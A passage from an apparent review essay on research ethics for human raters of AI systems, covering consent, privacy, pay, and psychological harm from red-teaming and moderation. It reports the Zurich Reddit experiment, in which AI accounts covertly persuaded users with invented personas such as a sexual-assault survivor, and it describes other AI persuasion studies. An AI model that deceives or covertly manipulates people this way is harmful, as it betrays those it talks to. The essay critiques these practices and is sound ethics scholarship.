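Audits can disagree widely even about the same conference, so the rise in the fourth column until about 2023 and the sharp fall afterward don't show that reporting of ethical review improved and then worsened. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 19% of NeurIPS papers from 2021 reported ethical review and 54% reported pay. McKee found that 53.6% of NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 reported review and 33.6% reported pay. The extra year can hardly explain this reversal.

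The choice of papers probably explains much of the difference. Hawkins and Mittelstadt included only studies that recruited through crowdsourcing platforms, while McKee's search also found user studies and studies with volunteers. Researchers are more likely to submit experiments on how people behave to an ethics board, and a study with volunteers may have no pay to report.

The two 2026 audits found different shares of papers reporting pay, 29% and 63%, for similar reasons. Both cover language-processing conferences in overlapping years. However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues count unpaid work as reported compensation, include dataset-building, and chose papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation. Such papers probably also describe their raters more fully.

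Language models may also miscount rare events. Mei and colleagues tested a model on 125 papers that people had already coded, and its answers about ethical review matched theirs 88% of the time. But only about 11% of papers report a review, so if the test papers were typical, a program that always answered "no" would have matched about 89% of the time. The hand-coded figure is better evidence, though people also found the coding difficult. On yes/no questions about five test papers, Mei and colleagues' coders matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

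Even a perfect count would measure only what authors wrote down. A board may have approved a study whose authors didn't think to mention the approval, or who removed the details to keep their submission anonymous and forgot to restore them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly do not treat missing information as evidence that a practice was absent. Some studies had nothing to send to a board, for instance because the authors were the only raters, but they still count in the denominator.

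### Did the conference checklists help?

In 2021 NeurIPS began asking authors to complete a checklist. For studies with crowdworkers or human subjects, NeurIPS asked whether the paper included the instructions given to participants, described the risks to them, "with links to Institutional Review Board (IRB) approvals, if applicable", and gave the estimated hourly wage and the total spent.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 4 of 34 crowdsourcing papers reported pay in 2020, and 26 of 48 did in 2021. The share reporting ethical review barely changed, from 6 of 34 to 9 of 48. The wording of the conference's questions may explain the difference. Every team that pays crowdworkers can state a wage, but the question about review says "if applicable", which lets authors decide whether it concerns them. Almost half the 2021 papers still didn't report pay after the conference had asked for it, so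 a direct question isn't enough by itself.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced a checklist in 2022, based on the NeurIPS one. It covers how the team recruited and paid its raters, how it obtained consent, whether an ethics board approved the protocol or found it exempt, and the raters' basic demographic characteristics.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that its paper reported. To look for an effect of the checklist, they compared the scores from 2022 onwards with a continuation of the 2018–2021 trend. Scores had risen steadily before the checklist, rose slightly further in 2022 and then more or less levelled off. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

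The levelling-off in scores doesn't show that the checklist failed. Four years is a short period for projecting a trend, and the earlier rise couldn't have continued forever. Authors may already have been responding to the NeurIPS checklist. The growth of model evaluation, which has poorer reporting, doesn't explain the levelling-off, because scores for dataset-building flattened at about the same time. The score also leaves out ethical review, so it can't show whether the checklist led more teams to seek review by a board.

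### How authors answer

The 2025 NeurIPS checklist has separate questions for pay and review, and teams can answer each with "Yes", "No" or "NA". The pay question asks for the instructions given to participants and "details about compensation (if any)", which is vaguer than the 2021 request for an hourly wage. The review question asks whether the paper describes the risks to participants, and whether the team disclosed those risks to them and obtained approval from an ethics board.

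For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements to study how similar different language models' answers are. On the paper's checklist, they answered "Yes" to the question about instructions and pay but "NA" to the one about risks and review, explaining that their annotation was "innocuous" and therefore didn't require approval. But the checklist's guidelines reserve "NA" for papers with no crowdsourcing and no human subjects, and the team had recruited 86 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific for one of its checks alone.

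The team was probably right about the risk, since it had filtered out toxic queries and its raters judged things like metaphors about time. Low risk is a reason to exempt a study, but it doesn't determine whether the raters are human subjects. This study also used the ratings to examine how individual preferences differ, which is close to research about the raters. The lead author's address is at the University of Washington, which lets researchers make their own decision about human subjects, so the team may have followed an accepted procedure, but it didn't specify this in its checklist answer.

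Other teams explain that they did the rating themselves. Mei and colleagues state that their audit needed no board review because the authors and trained collaborators coded published papers and collected no personal data. This argument is stronger because Kaushik and colleagues would class such coders as research staff, and the work consisted mostly of looking up facts. Authors who rate their own AI system can make the same argument for skipping review, but their ratings are much harder to trust.

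Counting "Yes" answers to the review question would also overestimate how many studies a board had reviewed. The question is whether the paper *describes* whether the team obtained approval, so a team that never approached a board could truthfully answer "Yes" if it disclosed this in the paper.

### Does low-risk rating need a board?

There is a good case against sending every rating study to an ethics board. Most crowdwork studies would probably qualify for exemption anyway, and a team may wait weeks for a board to confirm that. Reviewing them all would also leave boards less time for the studies that show people graphic abuse.

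Teams that declare their own studies harmless have a conflict of interest, and they may also not know enough to judge. Shmueli and colleagues point out that the harm depends on how sensitive each worker is to the content, and that a team using Mechanical Turk can't easily tell whether its workers are minors or belong to another vulnerable group. Some universities therefore require an application for all crowdsourced research. Conferences do little to catch a wrong declaration. Mei and colleagues note that authors complete checklists without outside validation and that reviewers rarely audit the answers.

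These objections are a good reason to ask for more than the word "innocuous", though they don't show that a full board must review every study that collects fluency ratings. According to Hawkins and Mittelstadt, the publisher Springer already requires authors to name the committee that approved or exempted a study and to give the reasons for any exemption. A team whose university lets it decide for itself whether a study needs review could similarly state, in two sentences, who made the decision, under which rule, and what the raters had to look at.

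## What must raters be told, and what may be collected about them?

Informed consent means that a person freely agrees to take part, knowing what the study involves and that they may stop. Universities usually expect it even for exempt studies. But exempt studies don't have to follow the federal rules on what a consent form must contain, so raters may learn only what the research team thinks to mention.

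The federal rules still make a good checklist. Section 46.116 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires consent to begin with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. It also requires the team to give people the information "a reasonable person would want to have", and it lists specific elements, most of which apply to rating AI outputs.

### The elements of consent in a real study

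*Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes the consent text from a small study in which 31 people in the United States, hired through Prolific, judged whether stories by three AI systems contained harmful bias. The ethics board at the Stevens Institute of Technology found the study exempt, so gaps in the consent text don't mean that the team broke the federal rules.

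The table compares the printed text with the federal elements, except two that mostly concern medical research. The last row covers something that isn't on the federal list.

| What to tell raters | What this means in a rating study | The printed text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the team wants to learn about the AI system | Covered: to understand harmful bias in model outputs |
| Duration | Number of items and likely time | Missing |
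| Procedure | What raters read and how they judge it | Covered, except for an attention check |
| Risks | What upsetting content they may see, and how much | Covered briefly: stereotypes, offensive language, sensitive topics |
| Benefits | Often none for the rater beyond pay | Missing, apart from the study's goal |
| Confidentiality | What could identify a rater, and who sees it | Covered: no names, email addresses or IP addresses |
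| Later use | Whether other researchers will get the ratings | Partly covered: research and quality evaluation only |
| Freedom to stop | How to stop, and what happens to pay and data | Partly covered: no penalty for stopping |
| Contacts | The team, and someone who can explain raters' rights | Study organizer only |
| Commercial training | Whether the ratings will train a product | Missing |

Shen and colleagues report that raters saw the expected duration, although the printed text doesn't include it. The duration would have been easy to estimate because the team wanted five ratings for each of 90 texts and required at least 30 seconds per text, which comes to about seven minutes for the average rater.

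The printed text also describes only one question per story, about bias, but the team asked a second, about fluency, and used it as an attention check to filter the ratings. A consent form can say that a task contains attention checks without identifying them, and it certainly should if a rater could lose money by failing one.

The content warning was probably adequate, because the team had chosen low-toxicity prompts. Similar wording would be too vague for an evaluation of replies about suicide or sexual violence, since "sensitive topics" could mean one rude story or two hundred accounts of abuse. Raters need to know what kinds of content they will see, how graphic it is and roughly how much there is. They can then decline the task, though those who accept may still need limits on their exposure.

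Under the printed text, raters may stop "at any time without penalty", which is close to the federal wording. Neither version makes clear whether someone who stops halfway gets half the pay. If a platform pays only for completed tasks, a rater who finds the content upsetting must either finish or lose the pay for the work done so far. Some will presumably finish without reading, which also makes the ratings worse. McKee recommends paying people for the time they spent, and researchers can promise this in one sentence of the consent form.

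McKee also wants consent forms to explain when raters can no longer withdraw their data. A team can't find one rater's answers after it has deleted the link between answers and identities, and it can't realistically withdraw them after publishing the dataset or training a model on it.

Promises to raters can also limit how a team later uses its data. Shen and colleagues told raters that they would report scores only in aggregate, which protects privacy but rules out publishing each rater's answers for research on human label variation. A team that hopes to release individual ratings must ask for permission before collecting them. Under the federal list, a team that collects identifiable private information must tell subjects whether it might remove the identifiers and share the data for future studies.

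The federal list mentions commercial profit only for biological samples. Researchers therefore need not tell raters that somebody could profit from using their preferences to train a chatbot, unless a reasonable person would want to know, as one probably would. McKee notes that many people may not want to support the development of new AI systems, and asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. This question directly concerns translators who rate machine translations. Shen and colleagues promised to use scores only for "research/quality evaluation", which seems to exclude commercial training, but raters would have to infer this.

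### How much can a team hide?

Telling raters everything about a study can bias their ratings. A rater who knows which reply came from the new model may favour it, and one who knows that the team expects older people to be more lenient may try to prove the team right or wrong. Even the specimen's stated goal of understanding harmful bias may make raters look harder for bias. That would affect the overall rate of bias they report more than the comparison of the three systems.

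Hiding the names of the systems is easy to justify, because the team can tell raters that the names are hidden. It is harder to justify hiding a fact that might have led them to refuse to take part.

The federal rules let an ethics board approve a consent form that omits or alters some listed elements. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, the team must have no practicable way to do it without the change, and the change must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, the team must supply the missing information afterwards. But unless the board waives consent altogether, it can't drop the requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want. This suggests a sensible test even for exempt studies, which is whether knowing the hidden fact would have changed a reasonable person's decision to take part. Few people would refuse because the left-hand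 reply came from a particular model, but more would refuse if they knew that a chatbot was going to manipulate them.

Experiments on persuasion often can't avoid the conflict between informing participants and getting valid results, since a warning may put people on their guard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed a fictional everyday problem with an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive. The consent form said that they would be talking to an AI system and might meet "mild persuasive language", and that "we will not describe all study details up front", to keep the results valid. This is partial disclosure, in which people agree to have some information withheld. It is more honest than saying nothing, but the form also compared manipulation to "everyday online messages", which arguably makes it sound more harmless than it is.

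Teams that use partial disclosure usually debrief participants afterwards, explaining what they hid. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* learned what the assistant's incentive had been, judged how wrong it was, and then received a full explanation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people learned only after the experiment that they had been talking to a language model.

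Research teams differ in how much they hide from participants. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments that didn't conceal the AI. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory went through a corrective debriefing before leaving. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants didn't know whether their partner was human or AI. The researchers avoided asking them to guess because most of them had several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones.

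Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it can't give people back the choice of whether to take part. People who close the browser early may never see the debriefing, and sometimes the researchers don't yet know the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human and AI persuaders tried to influence how people answered a quiz. The researchers later revealed who the persuader had been and gave the correct answers, except to questions that asked for forecasts. The experiment took place on 10 February 2025, and the team collected the forecast outcomes two weeks later, so anyone talked into a bad forecast would have left without a correction.

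Repeated concealment can also harm later studies. Crowdworkers take part in many experiments, and those who have learned that researchers hide things may start to distrust every consent form and guess at the hypothesis. A team can reduce this risk by hiding as little as possible. It can also let people withdraw their data after the debriefing, provided it records how many do.

### Confidentiality agreements

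Companies that show raters an unreleased model often have good reason to ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. McKee worries that these agreements may also deter raters from reporting harm, partly because they fear losing their pay.

The federal consent rules help raters only a little. A consent form can't make subjects waive their legal rights, or even appear to, and it can't release the researchers from liability for negligence. But the rules don't prohibit confidentiality agreements, and they usually don't cover companies that fund their own evaluations. Raters also get little benefit from a right to complain if they don't know they have it.

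A better agreement could forbid raters to describe the model's outputs or features in public, while stating plainly that they may discuss distress, pay and safety concerns with a doctor, a lawyer, a regulator or an ethics board. A rater who has spent a week reading about abuse should be able to tell a therapist what they read. The promise that speaking up won't affect pay belongs near the top, where people will read it.

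Some confidentiality also protects people outside the company. If the items are real conversations, raters must be able to keep other people's private information confidential.

### Chat users whose conversations become items

Invented test questions may not resemble what people ask a chatbot, so companies have an incentive to use real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to evaluate ChatGPT using real conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, which could include a whole conversation, summarized what the user seemed to want, and rated and criticized several possible replies. The aims included making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human, which are reasonable things to measure with human raters.

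Most users, however, didn't expect other people to read their conversations. In some of the prompts that 404 Media saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users imagined a contractor analyzing their conversations.

Contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter model removed personal information before they saw the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers. The dashboard sometimes showed a summary of the chatbot's memories about the user, including earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person might live. OpenAI's instructions told contractors to escalate tasks containing personal information, which helps, but a contractor has to read the information before escalating the task. A conversation can also describe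 a user's spouse, patient or employee, who may never have used ChatGPT.

Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users that people might read their chats. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who switch on a setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a line saying that humans review some saved chats. A setting that users must switch on is much closer to consent than a help page they may never open.

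Constantin argues that EU law already required OpenAI to inform users when it collected their conversations. She cites *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that this duty doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify anyone. So OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the contractors saw no usernames. The case concerned an EU agency and a parallel data protection law for EU institutions, so applying it to OpenAI is an inference, though a plausible one.

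A US university could do similar work without asking the users' permission. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) exempts secondary research on identifiable private information if the researchers record it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, don't contact them and don't try to re-identify them. A careful team might qualify, but keeping memory summaries next to the prompts would weaken its case.

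Asking users to donate conversations would respect their choice, but donors may hold back the most intimate chats, where a bad reply could do the most harm. Removing personal details can distort the ratings too, because a rater can't tell whether a reply suits someone's circumstances without knowing those circumstances. A team could show raters a personal detail only when the judgement depends on it, and record how often it had to exclude an item.

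### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Unlike chat users, who know that they are using an AI system, the people in a University of Zurich experiment didn't know that they were interacting with AI or that there was an experiment. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over roughly four months. The researchers measured success by "deltas", which original posters award to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view. These posters were in effect rating an AI system's arguments while believing that a person had written them.

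Some of the AI's comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement, a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault. A repost of that article, Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, reports that another language model guessed some posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the researchers could tailor comments to them. iAfrica reported that the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

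An ethics committee at the university reviewed the project in 2024. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were "not legally binding". Non-binding review protects people only if researchers choose to follow its advice. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval, although the principal investigator had received a warning.

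The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They complained to the university and told their members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reported that the ethics committee promised stricter oversight.

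According to The Decoder, the researchers defended the work as valuable for understanding and countering AI manipulation, and urged platforms to develop safeguards. But they decided not to publish. The moderators had feared that publication would encourage more such experiments. Others have since studied the material. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the bots' persuasive tactics.

The researchers' defence is partly convincing. People who spread propaganda with AI won't ask for consent, and volunteers who expect persuasion may resist it better than ordinary forum users. This explains why the team wanted to keep people unaware, but not why it needed to invent a rape survivor. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The invented identities weaken that result, because if a poster awarded a delta to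 a moving personal story, nobody can tell whether the argument or the lie changed their mind.

A later experiment shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion with participants' consent. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave informed consent after learning how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might see persuasive information. Yale and Columbia both considered the study exempt, and the team set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges. Its small effects don't refute the Zurich draft, because the setting and the measure were different and the warning may have made people more careful. Still, getting consent seems worth the small drawback of a warning that reveals neither the topic nor the timing of the persuasion.

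### The privacy cost of knowing who the raters are

A team can't test whether age, ethnicity, health or politics affects ratings unless it knows these things about its raters. Yet this information can embarrass people or expose them to discrimination, even if the dataset contains no names. McKee notes that making AI systems fair to marginalized groups requires data from their most vulnerable members, who then bear the privacy risk.

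Suppose the team behind the age comparison described earlier publishes each of its 300 raters' answers, with a random code in place of the platform ID. A reader of the file knows that a colleague took part, and knows where she lives, her age and her ethnicity. The invented numbers below show how many raters still match her as each fact is added.

| What the reader knows | Raters left, with exact answers | Raters left, with broad bands |
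|---|---|---|
| Where she lives | 12 (Leeds) | 300 (United Kingdom) |
| Also her age | 2 (63) | 84 (55 or over) |
| Also her ethnicity | 1 (Pakistani) | 6 (Asian) |

If the file records exact answers, three ordinary facts can be enough to single out one rater. A reader can then look up the rest of her row, including her politics, her health and all 200 of her judgements. Even though it uses random codes, such a file may also fail the Common Rule's exemption condition that subjects cannot be readily identified.

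The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats some of this information as especially sensitive. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The most obvious exception for a rating study is explicit consent. Another covers scientific research under EU or national law, with safeguards. Age and gender aren't on the list, though they can still be personal data.

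General agreement to take part is therefore a poor basis for asking about a rater's politics. The team should explain why it wants this information and get the rater's explicit consent to that use. The Court of Justice also held in 2022 that the rule can cover data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. A rater's judgements of political jokes might reveal their politics in this way, even if the team never asks how they vote.

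The simplest way to protect raters is to ask only questions that the analysis plan will use. Sensitive questions should be optional, with a "prefer not to say" answer that doesn't affect pay. The team should report how many raters declined to answer and not assume that they resemble those who answered. It should also store the answers separately from platform IDs, which can link a rater's answers across studies.

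Broad bands help a great deal, as the table shows, but they don't guarantee anonymity. If all six matching raters support the same party, the reader learns the colleague's politics without knowing which row is hers. Bands can also hide the effect the team wants to find. "Asian" combines people with very different backgrounds, and "55 or over" groups a working parent with someone long retired.

Teams can also suppress results for small groups, for instance those with fewer than ten raters. They have to check that readers can't recover the missing figure by subtraction. Suppose the average rater flagged 10.2% of replies across all 300 raters, and 10.0% across the 294 outside the suppressed group. The average for the remaining six follows at once:

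(300 × 10.2% − 294 × 10.0%) / 6 = 20%

Suppressing results for small groups affects minorities most, and the demographic analysis may have been meant to capture their views. Recruiting more minority raters is better than publishing results for six people, because it improves both the raters' privacy and the estimate. If the team can't recruit more, it can keep the detailed file under restricted access, use it for the analysis, and publish a version with broader categories. The consent form should describe both files, because a rater may be happy to tell one research team about an illness but not everyone who downloads the dataset.

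## What harm can rating do, and what reduces it?

Most rating tasks, such as comparing two summaries of a football match, are dull but harmless. The risk is mainly in safety work, where raters judge an AI system's worst outputs and sometimes have to provoke them first. There are good reasons to think this work can hurt people, but researchers have rarely measured how often it does, and they have tested few of the usual safeguards.

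### How the work can hurt

Repeated exposure to harmful content is the most obvious problem. A rater who can tolerate one description of torture may not be able to tolerate two hundred in a week. Harmful content can also appear unexpectedly. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022), by Kirk and colleagues, distinguishes harmful text that a study sets out to find from harmful text that turns up in unrelated work. A rater who signed up to judge grammar may get no warning before seeing a racist reply.

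Some raters also have to imagine abuse. In red-teaming, people attack an AI system to find out how it fails. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teamers who play a harasser or sex trafficker, plan how that person would misuse the system, and judge its output. Some first study hateful groups to learn how their members behave. This work can cause moral injury, which is distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code.

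Role-playing cruelty toward a chatbot may harm the person doing it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and they showed weaker signs when she communicated only by text. This makes harm from role-play more plausible, though a racing heart during an experiment is much less serious than lasting illness.

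The work can be more personal when the abuse targets the rater's own group. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people tried to make AI models produce stereotypes about their own group. One participant prompted the model to imagine a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional Korean university, then disparages the tutor to a friend. Participants drew on discrimination they had experienced and situations they worried about in daily life, which made them good at the task but could also make it painful. Their emotional responses differed from person to person and changed during the session.

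Many raters work alone. A crowdworker at home has no colleague to talk to after a distressing batch, and a confidentiality agreement may discourage them from telling anyone else. Gillespie and colleagues add that red-teamers may avoid discussing the material at home to protect their families.

### What clinicians have measured

The best clinical evidence comes from content moderators, who decide which posts an online platform should remove. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had handled content showing child abuse. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable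 depression.

A questionnaire can only suggest a diagnosis, so in a second study Gauthier and colleagues had trained clinical interviewers assess 19 moderators in the Seattle area. They compared the moderators with 26 people in data labelling or technical support whose jobs didn't normally involve distressing content.

| Measure | Moderators | Comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
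| Current PTSD, by interview | 5% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

Five moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but only one did according to the interview, so the questionnaire result doesn't establish that a quarter of moderators have PTSD. In the interviews, moderators' PTSD symptoms averaged about 6 on a scale that runs to 80, which is mild, while the comparison workers had almost none. This gap persisted three months later, but the groups no longer differed on depression. Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators and no comparison workers had one.

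The study can't show that moderation caused any of this, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody assessed the workers before they took the job, and some of the past depression may have come first. Other surveys of moderators give very different figures, so a team shouldn't put much weight on any single percentage. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and colleagues in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, while Gauthier and colleagues cite another by Spence's team in which 53% had distress at a clinical level.

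Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, images on a screen can count as a cause of PTSD if viewing them is part of someone's job. A person who labels violent images full time for an AI company does much the same work as a content moderator and probably faces similar risks.

The percentages don't apply to someone who spends twenty minutes judging rude replies on a crowdwork platform. Moderators see far more harmful material, and much of it shows real victims, whereas AI outputs are often text about invented ones. But moderators don't usually have to think up the abuse themselves, and almost all those in the Seattle study worked in a team, so a red-teamer working alone could be worse off in both respects.

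### Evidence from AI workers themselves

Gillespie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "little empirical research" on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Pendse and colleagues also report that Anthropic measured wellbeing in an early red-teaming study, whose participants felt positive about the tasks. These findings needn't conflict, because the effects may depend on how long the work lasts and how well it is run. Neither finding gives a rate of illness among red-teamers.

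AFP reported in *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025) that workers have sued the data company Scale AI. Some allege that it exposed them to traumatizing content without adequate safeguards, for example by having them converse with a chatbot about suicide and poisoning. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but said that it always warns workers, lets them stop at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller and vice-president of a workers' association, told AFP that the work meant spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes, with no mental health support.

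These are allegations and personal testimony, without a clinician's diagnosis. They are most useful for showing where a company's written safeguards may differ from what workers experience. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, found that only 23% had health insurance from their employer. That figure reflects their access to care, but it also doesn't measure how many were ill.

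### Warnings and opt-outs

*SURE* (2026), a project that built an AI safety dataset, used two precautions that have become customary. The researchers told the hiring company to warn crowdworkers about harmful content, and they generated part of the data with a language model to reduce people's exposure. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether they reduced distress.

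A warning must be specific to let people avoid material that they know will upset them. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) gives the composite example of a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" whose texts turn out to be messages to a suicide hotline. The study is based on interviews with 23 people who design such tasks for crowdworkers. Some thought an accurate task description was warning enough, others mentioned "sensitive" material without naming it, and a few described both the content and the reactions it might provoke. One designer assumed that regular internet users had already seen such material. Another heard from a worker who wrote that the task had given him PTSD.

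Designers often worry that a frank warning will scare workers away or affect their answers. But one of the 23 designers saw more short, vague answers after an inadequate warning. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that hiding the content may not protect the data either.

Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, showed mock-ups of warnings and filters to 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings. They disagreed about filters, because a setting that hides every "sensitive" task also hides paid work. Designers feared that too many people would turn on such a filter. One designer suggested letting workers list words they didn't want to see, and a platform employee said filtering by topic was promising if the platform could label tasks reliably.

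These sessions show what people prefer, but not whether warnings prevent distress. Qian, Suh and colleagues cite social media research in which some warnings may have made people more anxious before they saw the content, especially people with past trauma. This is a reason to write warnings calmly rather than omit them.

The right to opt out lets people decline a task after a warning, or stop if they react in a way they hadn't expected, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. One designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* assured workers that they could quit at any time without harm, even though those who quit lost their pay. People may also not notice when they should stop. Some workers in the design sessions said they had grown used to harmful content, and a designer worried that such numbness makes people less attentive to their own wellbeing.

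### Limits on exposure, and mixed tasks

Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators' daily hours of distressing content didn't predict PTSD or depression symptoms in either of their samples. This doesn't show that limiting time on upsetting items is useless. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because their employers already had caps, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of longer hours. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a review of other occupations that links greater exposure to trauma at work with more PTSD.

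A limit on daily rating time is therefore reasonable, but nobody knows whether it should be one hour or four. The number of items may matter more than the hours, and how severe the items are may matter more than either.

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits and sharing difficult tasks across a team, but cites no trial of either. Sharing doesn't reduce the total exposure. If 1,000 vile replies need rating, ten people can read 100 each or two can read 500 each. Sharing prevents harm if people can cope with 100 such replies but not 500. If every reply carries the same small risk, sharing makes the burden fairer but leaves the expected number of people harmed about the same.

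Mixing upsetting items with ordinary ones gives raters some relief and slows their exposure. The practice is common but largely untested. It can also affect the ratings, because a rude reply may seem milder after ten vile ones than after ten polite ones.

### Blurring and greyscale

In *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018), Dang, Riedl and Lease asked how little of an image a person needs to see to recognize that it is objectionable. They designed experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers classified blurred images, with measures of accuracy, ease of use and emotional wellbeing. A follow-up by Das, Dang and Lease, *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), tested interactive blurring, which lets workers uncover all or part of an image when necessary. The best designs reduced the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate.

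*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, a 2019 trial with working reviewers, found that showing images in greyscale helped. Reviewers found a full blur hard to work with. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), partial blurring reduced negative feelings by an average of 25.54%, and 103 of 107 participants could still interpret the image. A filter that made images look like paintings sometimes caused additional unease.

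This evidence is better than the evidence for most safeguards, but it covers how people feel during or soon after viewing. It doesn't show that fewer people become ill after a year of the work.

Whether blurring or greyscale is suitable also depends on what the team wants to know. A rater can probably tell from a blurred picture whether an image generator has produced nudity, but not whether the skin looks realistic. Raters couldn't judge colour from a greyscale picture. Neither technique helps much with text, because a rater has to read a threat to judge how serious it is. An interface could keep a reply hidden until the rater clicks on it, which would at least let them choose when to read it.

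### Counselling and colleagues

Large employers often offer counselling, but crowdworkers rarely get more than a link to a helpline. Even a good service may go unused because of stigma or because people fear for their jobs. Yet Gillespie and colleagues describe organizers who considered a red-teaming event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. Raters may also see mood monitoring as surveillance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest giving workers confidential feedback that the employer can't trace to individuals.

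Psychotherapy is a well-established treatment for PTSD and depression, but preventing illness in raters is a different task. Gauthier and colleagues found that negative thoughts about oneself and the world were the strongest predictor of symptoms, including those three months later. They propose training people to question such thoughts. They also call for trials of workplace changes, and a trial of this training with raters would be just as useful.

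Talking to other people about the work may help as much as counselling. In the international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. In both samples, those who thought their workplace took wellbeing less seriously were more depressed. Depression can itself make people withdraw and think less of their employer, so the cause is unclear. Still, a private channel where raters can talk to one another costs little to provide.

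### DeepMind's protocol for rating toxic text

The 2021 DeepMind study of toxic text combined most of these safeguards. Welbl and colleagues used human raters to check whether several methods of making language models less toxic worked. The raters saw the start of a text and a model's continuation, then judged whether the continuation was toxic.

Besides the ethics committee's review, there was a pilot in which the researchers rated some of the text themselves. The contractors then had about an hour of training, including a module on wellbeing, and could ask the researchers about anything unclear in the task.

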